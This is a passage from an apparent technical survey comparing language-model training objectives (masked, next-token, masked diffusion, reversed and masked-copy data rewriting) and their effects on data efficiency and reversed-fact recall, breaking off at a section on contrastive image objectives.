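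A simpler explanation may be that the Ettin models switched too late. Their additional training made up about 2% of the total, compared with a third in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiment. It also used a lower masking rate, 15% instead of 40%, so the Ettin decoders were trained to predict about 7.5 billion masked tokens, compared with about 21 billion for the other models. Wang and colleagues gave a causal decoder 51 billion tokens of masked training, almost a quarter of the total, after its first 168 billion. After fine-tuning on instructions, it clearly beat a decoder trained only on next-token prediction for all 219 billion tokens. Training a model on trillions of tokens with the switch after the first quarter would separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this.

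### A causal detour

Experiments by Touchent and de la Clergerie provide a partial test. They took encoders that had completed general training and adapted them to biomedical text. They trained one version with masking throughout. They trained the other with next-token prediction for most of the new text, then returned to masking for a final phase a tenth as long. Both versions used the same data and amount of computation.

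If a causal phase helps only because it lets the model learn more from scarce data, the detour should help most when the text is unfamiliar. The results fit this prediction. The French encoder had trained on general web text without biomedical sources, and the detour raised its average score on eight French medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. The English encoder had probably seen biomedical papers, and it gained only 0.5 points from a detour of 10 billion tokens and 0.3 points from one of 50 billion.

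A larger English model fits this pattern less well, since it gained 0.8 points with 50 billion tokens, more than the smaller model gained with either amount. The two English datasets also differed in composition, and a change from 0.5 to 0.3 points is too small to establish a trend.

The advantage also lasted after the return to masking. On three of the French tasks, the detour model led by 2.2 points after 1 billion tokens of renewed masking and by 1.3 points after 5 billion. Neither the final objective nor the text can explain this lead, since both were the same for the two versions.

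To find where the advantage comes from, Touchent and de la Clergerie repeated the French experiment with parts of the 22-layer network frozen. When they froze the lowest eight layers during the causal phase, the average fell to 59.3, statistically indistinguishable from the 58.9 of the model trained only on masking. The average stayed at 61.2 when they instead froze seven middle layers during that phase, or froze the lowest layers only during the return to masking. The causal phase therefore helps only if it changes the lowest layers. The researchers did not freeze the same layers in the model trained only on masking, so the experiment does not show whether masked training depends on them just as much.

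They attribute the changes in the lowest layers to the larger number of scored tokens. In a related test, they hid an invented medical fact in a long document and trained a classifier to detect it from the encoder's summary vector. Accuracy was 62.2% with the detour and 51.6%, close to chance, without it.

These results don't directly contradict the Ettin results, because the biomedical models began and ended as encoders, whereas the switched Ettin decoders had never trained on masking before. But the detour shows that the order of objectives can affect a finished model, even one that had already learned from a large corpus.

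### Training on both objectives at once

Some models use both objectives throughout training. Charpentier and Samuel (2024) built one called GPT-BERT in *GPT or BERT*. A masked model normally predicts a hidden token at that token's own position, but GPT-BERT predicts it one position earlier, where a causal model would predict it. The same network can then learn from both kinds of example, and only the input and the attention mask have to change.

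Charpentier and Samuel trained models on 100 million words with different proportions of masked and next-token prediction, then tested each model with both bidirectional and causal attention. With bidirectional attention, the best models had trained mostly or entirely on masked prediction. With causal attention, the best models had spent half to three quarters of their training on masked prediction, and they outperformed models trained only on next-token prediction.

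Using masking in just 6.25% of the training examples raised accuracy with a bidirectional mask by 33.3 points over purely causal training on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On MNLI, the purely causal model gained only 0.7 points from attending in both directions during fine-tuning. This gain grew to more than 3 points as the share of masked training increased, so the models had to learn to use the words to the right of a given position.

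In *AntLM*, which Touchent and de la Clergerie discuss, Yu and colleagues (2024) alternated between the masked and causal objectives from one pass through the data to the next. On 10 million words, this improved an encoder by 2.2 points and a decoder by 1.0. Both projects used tiny corpora that the models saw many times, and mixing the objectives may help less when there is plenty of new text.

### Similar knowledge in different representations

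The training objective also affects what a model represents internally, which test scores do not measure. In an early comparison, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) trained the same architecture on the same text from the same initial parameters, using next-token prediction, masking or translation. It then estimated how much information each layer's representation of a token contained about that token's identity. In the next-token model, this information declined from layer to layer as the model formed its prediction of the following token. In the masked model, it declined at first but returned in the top two layers, where the model reconstructs the token. Changing the objective altered the representations much more than changing the random initialization did.

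In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about linguistic properties?*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) got almost the opposite impression. They trained BERT on 2.7 billion tokens with five objectives, all with two-sided attention. One was ordinary masking, and another was detecting words that had been shuffled or replaced. In the other three, which seem to have little to do with language, the model had to predict only the first character of a hidden word, the sum of its character codes modulo 5, or a random label from 0 to 4.

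They then trained small classifiers to predict nine linguistic properties from the representations. For the tense of the main verb, accuracy was between 86.0% and 88.7% with every objective except random labels. For the top-level structure of the sentence, accuracy was 76.9% with ordinary masking and 81.4% with predicting character sums. Alajrami and Aletras concluded that the data and the size of the model may matter more than the objective.

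This supports the comparative version of data-dominance, but the objectives were more similar than they look. A hidden word determines its first character and its character sum, so a model that can guess the word can predict both. Random labels do not depend on the word, and BERT trained with them reached only 72.1% on tense. In two smaller models, however, random labels did almost as well as the other objectives on most properties, which is hard to explain. Alajrami and Aletras also never varied the training text, so they could not measure how much it mattered.

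Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's representations, can miss differences that matter in use. Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, trained two Turkish encoders for 10,000 steps each, one on masking alone and the other on next-token prediction for the first quarter and masking for the rest. Probes identified grammatical categories, topics and other properties about equally well from both, with average accuracies of 78.6% for the masking-only model and 79.2% for the other. But when the researchers used the raw representations to search for passages, without any training for retrieval, the right passage was among the first ten results 9.9% of the time for the masking-only model and 26.3% for the other.

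Yılmaz and colleagues attribute this to how the vectors are arranged. In the model trained only on masking, a single direction accounted for 28.1% of the variation between vectors, compared with 11.9% in the model that started with causal training. A linear probe can ignore a dominant direction, but a search that ranks passages by cosine similarity has no way to reduce its weight, so it can obscure differences in meaning. The comparison used one training run per schedule and only about 9.4 billion tokens. The advantage may not last in longer training, given how quickly the benefit for retrieval disappeared in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' English models.

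## Masked diffusion and next-token prediction when data is repeated

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. Developers who run out of new text can train for several epochs, or full passes through the dataset they already have. Over many epochs, next-token prediction learns faster than masked diffusion at first but starts to overfit far sooner.

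### The same problem or a new one

Next-token prediction gives the model the same prediction tasks in every epoch. In "The early bird catches the worm", the model has to predict "worm" from the same five words on the first pass and on the hundredth. Eventually it can lower its training loss only by memorizing the sentence, which does not help it predict other text. Its validation loss, measured on text outside the training set, then starts to rise.

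Masked diffusion draws a new masking rate and hides a new selection of words each time the model trains on a text. There are 63 ways to hide at least one word of a six-word text. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the number of ways has more than 600 digits, so the model almost never gets the same problem twice. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2ᴸ masked versions of a text of L tokens with the L beginnings used in next-token prediction, but notes that many of the masked versions differ too little to teach the model anything new. The variety delays overfitting but doesn't prevent it. In runs of up to 1,000 epochs, the paper's diffusion models overfitted too, and did so sooner when the model was large and the dataset small.

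This variety makes learning slower. Masked diffusion scores only half of the tokens on average and spreads its training over many different tasks. For a single pass over plentiful text, Wang and colleagues cut the compute it needs from 12.8 to 3.0 times that of next-token prediction by using a model that generates blocks of four tokens from left to right, with diffusion only within each block. This makes the model much closer to next-token prediction.

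### Where diffusion overtakes

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether diffusion needs that much more compute or that much more data. Single-pass comparisons can't separate the two, because more compute there also means more text. The researchers trained 100 models with each objective, ranging from 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text for up to 800 epochs. Both kinds of model used the same architecture and the same hyperparameters, which earlier work had tuned for next-token prediction, and differed only in the attention mask and the prediction target.

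After one epoch on 100 million tokens, the validation loss was 7.07 for next-token prediction and 10.65 for diffusion. The diffusion model had learned almost nothing, since guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8. With more epochs, diffusion overtook next-token prediction. The best next-token model reached 3.71 after 50 epochs, and longer training made the loss worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting.

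To measure how quickly repeated text loses its value, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a formula from earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues:

effective data = U + U · R · (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R)).

U is the number of unique tokens, E is the number of epochs, and R is a constant fitted to the training runs. The larger R is, the longer repetition remains useful. R was about 31 for next-token prediction and 494 for diffusion. By this formula, 100 epochs are worth as much as one pass over 31 times as much new text for next-token prediction, and over 91 times as much for diffusion. The estimate for next-token prediction is less reliable because the formula fitted those models less well (the coefficient of determination was 0.76, against 0.98 for diffusion). The formula assumes that every additional epoch helps, but Kim and colleagues also found that the loss of their next-token models eventually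 rose.

The compute at which masked diffusion catches up with next-token prediction grows as the amount of unique text to the power 2.174. With ten times as much unique text, next-token prediction stays ahead until training uses about 150 times as much compute. Most of that increase would be needed anyway, because a single pass over ten times the text with a model ten times as large takes 100 times the compute.

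Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared their best diffusion and next-token models on nine benchmarks. The diffusion model scored higher on eight after training on 100 million unique tokens and on seven after 500 million. Its largest lead at 500 million was on science questions, 79.1% to 67.8%, but several other scores were close to chance.

Ni and colleagues found the same crossover with larger models and more text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a total of 96 billion tokens and varied how many of these were unique. Diffusion overtook next-token prediction when there were 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, and a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. With more unique text, next-token prediction stayed ahead to the end of training. But in a longer run that repeated 10 billion tokens of mostly Python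 code for about 150 epochs, diffusion overtook it early on one pair of programming benchmarks and near the end of training on another pair.

The choice of measure also matters because a crossover in validation loss can come well before one in accuracy. Ni and colleagues found that a next-token model kept getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones after its validation loss began to rise. The model had become overconfident about some text, which raises the loss, but the gap between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers kept widening.

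### Masked inputs without the diffusion loss

Masked diffusion differs from next-token prediction in that it corrupts the input by hiding tokens, predicts tokens in many orders, computes the loss only on the hidden ones and lets the model attend in both directions. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of input corruption separately in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. One model kept the causal mask and the next-token loss, but a random share of the tokens in its input was hidden, so it had to predict each next token from an incomplete context. The researchers also tried two standard forms of regularization, or methods for reducing overfitting. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's activations at each training step, and weight decay shrinks all the parameters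 slightly toward zero.

| Training | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.8 |
| Next-token prediction from masked inputs | 48.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| Next-token prediction, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Next-token prediction, 10% dropout | 51.3 |

Masking the next-token model's inputs produced almost all of the improvement that diffusion did, and the two models' validation losses were nearly identical. Ordinary dropout helped more than either. However, only the next-token model received the extra regularization, so the table does not show that next-token prediction would beat a diffusion model regularized to the same degree.

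Two other groups had tried masked inputs with less success. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that neither masking tokens nor dropping attention weights improved the validation loss of their next-token models. Ni and colleagues found that masking 10% of the input helped, as did dropout, but both fell well short of diffusion, and heavy masking ruined the model. Part of the disagreement may come from how the groups masked. Gao and colleagues drew a new rate for each text, as diffusion does, while Ni and colleagues used a fixed rate for the whole run. Ni and colleagues also had less text relative to the size of their model, and diffusion has the most to gain under those conditions. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, diffusion led plain next-token prediction by just 1.3 points.

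Prabhudesai and colleagues had more success when they varied the order of prediction. They trained next-token models on each text in its normal order and in up to 15 fixed scrambled orders. Each added order lowered the validation loss and delayed overfitting, and with all 16 orders the loss came close to diffusion's. This suggests that the variety of prediction tasks matters, not just the noise in the input.

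In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such changes within next-token training. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens and always tested it on ordinary next-token prediction.

| Change during training | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
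| Mask 15% of the input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of the input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Read half of the texts from right to left | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, read right to left and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Predicting ahead lowered the loss only when the model still predicted the next token most of the time, about 64% in the successful version. When all five distances were equally common, the lowest loss was 4.016, the same as without any change. Replacing 15% of the tokens and predicting ahead each helped separately, but they interfered with each other when combined. Together they reached only 3.995, presumably because the replacements made distant tokens too hard to predict.

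Chen and colleagues report that a fourth kind of change, moving the middle of a text to its end, gave no benefit. In their results, it did lower the best loss, to 3.947, but the model started to overfit at epoch 16, as early as the unmodified one.

A single model can also be trained on both objectives. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, extended the approach of their earlier GPT-BERT to masked diffusion. They trained 50 models, each with 470 million parameters and on 32 billion tokens, using data that ranged from new text to a small dataset repeated 128 times. The scores below are averages over nine tasks, scaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. All come from using the models as ordinary next-token predictors.

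| Epochs | Next-token prediction only | Best mixture | Share of next-token training in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 63/64 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 3/4 |
| 128 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 1/8 |

With 128 epochs, the best mixture used next-token prediction for the equivalent of 16 epochs and masked diffusion for the rest. This doubled the score from 9.4, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the model that scored 9.4 had overfitted badly and would have done better if training had stopped earlier.

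### Stronger regularization

All of these next-token baselines used weight decay of 0.1 or less, and Kim and colleagues had shown that this is far too little for repeated data. They trained next-token models on 200 million tokens and searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs at each model size. For the largest models, the best weight decay was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million when both used the usual value, but with the tuned values the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

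*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then trained models on both objectives with strong weight decay. The table shows validation losses after training on 100 million unique tokens.

| Training | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, usual weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Masked diffusion, usual weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
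| Next-token prediction, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Masked diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

The first two rows reproduce the advantage for diffusion that Prabhudesai and colleagues and Ni and colleagues found. The advantage disappears in the last two rows. Xu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gap was largely due to too little regularization of the next-token models.

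Xu and colleagues also tested whether masked inputs help once weight decay is strong. They trained the model on the next-token loss for the intact text plus 0.4 times the same loss for a copy with up to half of its tokens masked. This lowered the validation loss by about 0.006 in a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 in one with 1.4 billion. The gain was small but appeared at every model size and with each of five random seeds. They estimate that it matches the gain from having about 1.3 times as much unique text. They also report a 10-point improvement on a set of yes-or-no questions, but this is less impressive because the model without masked inputs had scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

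### How much the diffusion loss contributes

Diffusion seems to do better on repeated data mostly because it overfits less, and there are other ways to reduce overfitting in next-token training. At 257 million parameters, diffusion led next-token prediction by 0.28 under the usual settings, but better regularization and tuning improved next-token prediction by 0.46. Gao and colleagues measured a smaller lead for diffusion, and masking inputs without using the diffusion loss accounted for nearly all of it. None of these experiments shows a clear benefit from the diffusion loss itself once the next-token model is well regularized.

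These results do not rule out an advantage for diffusion, either. Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for strongly regularized next-token prediction, but for diffusion they changed only the weight decay. They also scored diffusion as an average over random orders. In Wang and colleagues' single-pass experiments, the loss at the largest compute budget was about 0.05 lower when models were scored in the order they generate text, judging by the fitted curves. A correction of that size would put the diffusion model with 664 million parameters slightly ahead. The remaining gap in the table also shrinks with model size, from 0.11 to 0.02, so diffusion might do better in larger models even without the correction.

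In the experiments on prediction order, Prabhudesai and colleagues used the usual weight decay of 0.1, and Chen and colleagues used only 0.033. Some of their gains from scrambled orders, right-to-left reading and more distant targets might therefore also disappear if the baseline were properly regularized.

The result only partly supports data-dominance. Two objectives that had looked very different on the same repeated text gave similar losses after better tuning, much as the limit version predicts. But the tuning mattered more than the choice of objective, and Betker's post lists hyperparameters among the things that do not matter. Similar losses also do not imply similar knowledge. Weight decay may keep a model from memorizing its training text, but it does not train the model to predict a name from a description, which reversed questions require.

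### The openings of generated stories

Vicentino's small experiment with children's stories tested how repeating training data affects the text that models write. Training lasted about six and a half epochs, and the autoregressive model began to overfit between the fourth and fifth. Vicentino suggests that the changing masks protected the diffusion model from overfitting, though its larger size is another possible reason.

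Of the autoregressive stories, 99.8% began with "Once", while 93.4% of the diffusion stories had a unique opening, but over their full length the two sets were almost equally varied. The share of two-token sequences that were distinct was 29.7% in the diffusion stories and 27.5% in the autoregressive ones, and for four-token sequences the autoregressive stories were slightly more varied. Some of the unusual openings may also be fragments rather than new ways to begin a story. One published diffusion sample starts in the middle of a conversation and reaches "Once upon a time" a few sentences later.

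The comparison used a single random seed, and the diffusion model had 31.6% more parameters, but the main limit is that the two models were sampled with different settings, which could account for much of the contrast in the openings. The autoregressive sampler drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. If a model gives "Once" a probability of 90% or more as the first word, this rule removes every alternative, and all of its stories begin with "Once" even if the model has learned the true share of other openings. Comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to the first word, before any sampling, would show whether the objectives led them to learn different openings.

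## Getting the effect of a new objective by rewriting the data

Next-token models trained on repeated text recovered much of masked diffusion's advantage when researchers masked their inputs or scrambled the word order. A defender of data-dominance can use this result to argue that none of the earlier comparisons used the same data. On this view, a network trains on inputs and targets rather than on the corpus itself, so two objectives that split the same sentence into different inputs and targets are training on different data.

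Researchers who design objectives often describe them this way. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), every objective turns a stretch of text into a corrupted input and a target, and the model then learns to predict the target by maximum likelihood. *UL2* (2022) adds that one pretraining objective can be approximately reduced to another. "The early bird catches the worm" gives pairs such as these:

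- **Next-token prediction:** "The early bird catches the" → "worm"
- **Masked language modeling:** "The ■ bird catches the ■" → "early", "worm"
- **Right-to-left prediction:** "worm the catches bird" → "early"

The loss is −log p(target | input) in each case. If the objectives differ only in their pairs of input and target, then training an ordinary next-token model on a text file of another objective's pairs should produce that objective's behavior. Two early papers did this for filling gaps in text. Donahue, Lee and Liang (2020), in *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks*, trained ordinary language models on text with gaps followed by the missing words, and the models learned to fill gaps. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, got the same ability by moving a span from the middle of a document to its end, without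 harming left-to-right generation. Reversed questions are a harder test, because models given ordinary next-token training score close to zero on them.

### Reversing the text but not the names

Golovneva and colleagues add a reversed copy of every training text, shuffle the copies in with the originals, and train on both with the usual next-token loss. They tried several ways of reversing, illustrated here with the sentence about Valentina Tereshkova:

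| Reversal | Training text |
|---|---|
| Word by word | space to travel to woman first the was Tereshkova Valentina |
| Names kept whole | space to travel to woman first the was Valentina Tereshkova |
| Random segments | to space / woman to travel / was the first / Valentina Tereshkova |

Token reversal works like word reversal but also reverses the fragments within a word. The researchers keep names whole by using software to detect them. Using random segments doesn't require this software. A program cuts the text into pieces of 1 to k tokens, puts a marker between them, and chooses new places to cut each time it uses the text.

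All of these copies put the description before the name, but word reversal trains the model to produce "Tereshkova" first and "Valentina" second. A normal answer starts with "Valentina", and the reversed copy never trains the model to produce that word right after the description. Kitouni and colleagues' token-reversed copies failed on multi-token keys for the same reason.

Golovneva and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of invented names to measure the effect of name length. They trained on every fact stated forward and half of the facts also stated backward, then tested the other half backward.

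| Copies added | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Names kept whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With two-word names, the model could apparently convert a backward name into a forward one, but it lost this ability as names got longer.

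A test with biographies of 100,000 invented people shows how closely models' answers follow the predictions they were scored on in training. The models received all six details of a person's life and had to name the person.

| Copies added | Full name | Last name only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Word by word | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Names kept whole | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.8% | 1.1% |

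Models trained on word-reversed text could give almost everyone's last name but no one's full name. When the reversal kept names whole, models could recite the full name but almost never give the last name by itself. Each model could start only with the part of the name that came first in its reversed text.

All of these models scored 0.2% or less when given only the birth date. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes at the end of a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from all the other details. Kitouni and colleagues' random-rate masking reached 68% on a similar question, though with a tenth as many people. Random-rate masking sometimes hides most of the details but leaves the birth date visible, which a reversed copy never does. Reversal adds only one more order of prediction, while the any-order objective covers every order.

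Golovneva and colleagues also used reversed copies in pretraining, with models of 1.4 billion parameters. One baseline used the same amount of computation as the reverse-trained models, so it trained on twice as much original text. The other used the same amount of original text, so it trained for half as long. In the tests on real celebrities, a question counted as answered if any of ten attempts was right.

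| Original text and order | Parent from child | Child from parent | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens, normal order | 3.9% | 3.9% | 49.4 |
| 1 trillion, normal order | 2.7% | 3.2% | 47.5 |
| 1 trillion, normal and reversed with some names whole | 3.8% | 10.4% | 47.6 |
| 1 trillion, normal and reversed in random segments | 4.5% | 6.6% | 48.8 |

Reversed copies helped more with finding the child than a second trillion tokens of new text did, although the scores stayed low. Detecting names takes a lot of compute, so only 5% of the reversed text in the third row kept names intact. The benchmark gain over the second row is harder to interpret because the reverse-trained models took twice as many training steps. No run repeated the same trillion tokens in normal order, so a second pass in normal order might have helped just as much.

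The rewriting worked much better in fine-tuning on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. When the original sentences put the name first, random segments of up to 25 tokens raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at naming the person from 0% to 96.3%. When the description came first, they raised accuracy at giving the description from 2.3% to 70.7%. Segments of up to five tokens gave only 10.7%, and keeping only names whole gave 5.7%, so the unit that stays in normal order has to be about as long as the answer. Lv and colleagues' blank infilling and BICO never got above 2% at giving the description, though Golovneva and colleagues scored a little more leniently, accepting the exact description anywhere in the first 64 tokens.

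### Adding sentences that state no new facts

Reverse training gives the model the missing prediction directly. The identity bridge of Ma and colleagues doesn't, which makes it the more surprising case. For each of 100 invented couples, the training file contained three kinds of question and answer:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
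- The name of Bob is Bob.

With this file, a pretrained Llama model got nearly half of the reversed questions right.

The one-layer model used earlier helps to explain this. Its answers depend on a table Y, where Y(A, B) is the weight from A to B. Ma and colleagues build this table as the product of two trained matrices, as transformers do. Gradient descent then tends toward the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) among those that fit the training sentences. For a single couple, and leaving out the words for the relation, the square of this norm is

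Y(A, A)² + Y(A, B)² + Y(B, A)² + Y(B, B)² + 2 · |Y(A, A) · Y(B, B) − Y(A, B) · Y(B, A)|.

Suppose that fitting a sentence requires a weight of 1, and let y be the untrained weight from Bob to Alice. With only the forward fact, Y(A, B) is 1, and the expression is 1 + y² + 2|y| if the two identity weights stay at zero. This is lowest at y = 0, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife. Adding the identity sentences sets Y(A, A) and Y(B, B) to 1, and the expression becomes 3 + y² + 2|1 − y|. This falls from 5 at y = 0 to its minimum of 4 at y = 1, so training creates a weight from Bob to Alice even though no sentence requires one.

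"Bob" now supports the answers "Bob" and "Alice" equally, so the relation determines the answer. From the forward facts, the model has learned to favor husbands over wives when given "husband of". If it represents "wife of" as the exact opposite, as Ma and colleagues assume, then it favors wives when given "wife of" and answers "Alice".

This effect depends on the model as well as the added sentences. In Zhu and colleagues' version of the one-layer model, training adjusts each entry of Y directly, so "The name of Bob is Bob" would raise the weight from Bob to Bob and lower his weights to all the wives equally. The right wife would gain no advantage.

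The pretrained model's results also depended on wording, name length and weight decay. With the plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", which means the same as the roundabout version, the model never learned the reversed facts and eventually answered about 60% of the questions by repeating the husband's name. With the roundabout version, accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, about 50% for names of two tokens, and 10% for names of three. Raising weight decay from 0.15 to 0.30 increased accuracy from 12% to 55% on the same training file. Ma and colleagues connect this to the theory, because weight decay also pushes a product of matrices toward a small nuclear norm.

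### Putting a masked copy before the full text

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) test the reply most directly with masked fine-tuning, in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (also known as *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*). Each training example has a prompt, which contains a masked copy of a passage and an instruction to restore it, followed by the full passage. The share of masked tokens varies randomly between 5% and 95%, and the next-token loss covers only the full passage.

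Suppose the masked copy reads "■ ■ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the model then has to write "Daphne" at the start of the full sentence, the description already stands before it. The loss therefore gains the term that ordinary training on this sentence lacks,

−log p(Daphne | … is the director of "A Journey Through Time" …),

and the model can keep its causal attention mask. Masking the inputs of a single copy, as in the pretraining method of *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction* (2025), cannot add this term, because the model still predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

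Pan and colleagues tested the method on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, 100 invented biographies and Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. The table shows their results for Llama with 8 billion parameters and for LLaDA, the masked diffusion model of similar size. The score is the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The celebrity columns cover sentences that put the name first.

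| Training | Celebrities, forward | Celebrities, reversed | Biographies, forward | Biographies, reversed | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original text | 37.4 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 37.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama, with paraphrases in the same order | 91.0 | 0.4 | 96.2 | 0.1 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| Llama, with reversed copies, names whole | 63.7 | 12.5 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 60.9 | 42.5 |
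| Llama, masked copy before the text | 65.8 | 94.9 | 97.1 | 59.8 | 98.0 | 93.0 |
| LLaDA, masked diffusion | 87.3 | 91.3 | 89.2 | 69.6 | 90.8 | 77.8 |

Trained on masked copies, a next-token model roughly matched masked diffusion on reversed questions and scored higher on the Wikipedia articles. Three other Llama and Qwen models gave similar results. All these scores come from the training checkpoint that did best on the test questions, so they are somewhat optimistic, but this selection cannot explain gaps of 50 points or more.

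The method works only if the model has to infer hidden words from visible ones. When Pan and colleagues replaced the masked copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so varied text in the prompt is not enough. Training failed completely when they left the copy unmasked, because the model could copy the passage. The method roughly doubles the computation per training step because each text appears twice.

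Reverse training did much worse here than in Golovneva and colleagues' experiments, where a Llama model with 7 billion parameters named 89.7% of the celebrities after training on reversed copies that kept names whole. Pan and colleagues used no paraphrases with this method, and forward scores were also low, especially for the biographies. Part of the problem may therefore have been using a statement from training to answer a question about it, in either direction.

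A model trained on rewritten data can also give the same answers as a model trained with another objective but represent the facts differently. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' tests with abstract symbols, masked language models and models trained on masked copies both answered reversed questions with almost perfect accuracy. Internally, however, the models trained on masked copies represented a reversed fact like an unrelated fact, while the masked language models represented it like another fact about the same entity.

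### What the rewriting brings in

Some ways of rewriting a corpus add knowledge that the corpus did not contain. The crudest is to write out the reversed facts. Chaudhry and colleagues did not do this in their celebrity experiment because it would have put the test answers into the training data. Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini paraphrase the Wikipedia articles with the information reordered, which raised Llama's score on reversed questions to 62.8. The paraphrasing required a model that could already interpret the articles. The identity bridge requires someone to know that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", and keeping names whole requires software that recognizes names.

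Masking and random segments don't require this. A short program can do either without distinguishing names from verbs, and the result contains no information about the world beyond what was in the original sentences. These cases are the most useful for judging the reply because the improvement must come from the rule that determines which words the model predicts and what context it is given, rather than from new facts.

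### Where the reply works and where it fails

The reply works for objectives that predict tokens from other tokens. All of them minimize a sum of the form

Σ w · −log p(target | input),

and they differ in the list of inputs, targets and weights w. In masked diffusion, for instance, the weight is 1/t. Chen and colleagues designed their experiments on repeated text on this principle, changing only the inputs and labels while leaving the loss and the architecture alone. All seven of the modified models that they tested on five benchmarks did better on average than the unmodified one, though by only 0.2 to 2.3 points.

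Even here the equivalence has practical limits. A causal model can use the words after a gap to fill it only if the rewriting puts them earlier in the sequence, as Pan and colleagues' masked copy does. The full list of masked examples is also far too long to write down, so Pan and colleagues generate new masks during training. The training data is therefore the corpus plus a program that masks it, not a finished dataset that someone could hand over.

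Other objectives have no list of targets that could be written into the data in advance. In predictive-embedding methods, the targets are vectors that change at every training step, and no meaningful ones exist before training. Someone could use the vectors from a finished model as labels for a new one, but only after training the first model with the original objective.

Contrastive losses compare examples with one another. A researcher can list in advance which views of a photograph belong together, but the loss for a pair also depends on the rest of the batch and on the vectors the network currently produces.

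The reply also fails when two losses score the same pairs differently. Suppose one input occurs three times in the training data, with targets 0, 0 and 9. A model that minimizes squared error should predict the mean, 3, while a model that minimizes absolute error should predict the median, 0. Changing the 9 to a 0 would make 0 the best prediction under squared error too, but whoever made that change would first have to work out which prediction minimizes absolute error.

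Where the reply does work, it weakens Betker's original claim, which implied that reading a dataset is enough to predict the model. A person who reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" cannot tell whether a model trained on it will name the film's director. They would also need to know whether training hid her name, reversed the sentence or put a masked copy in front of it. If "data" includes those choices, it includes most of what other people mean by the objective, and no experiment with masking could count against data-dominance. If "data" means only the corpus, the claim is false, as Lv and colleagues' experiment with GLM showed.

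## Contrastive and reconstruction objectives on the same images

Training contrastive and reconstruction models on the same photographs tests the effect of the objective. It is hard to argue that only the training examples changed, because no prepared list of inputs and targets can reproduce a contrastive loss. The best-known contrastive method is SimCLR, by Chen and colleagues, and the best-known reconstruction method is the masked autoencoder (MAE), by He and colleagues.

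### SimCLR's projection head

SimCLR trains a network to give two altered views of the same photograph more similar vectors than it gives views of different photographs. A convolutional encoder turns each view into a vector h of 2,048 numbers. A small projection head then turns h into a vector z of 128 numbers, and the loss compares the z vectors.

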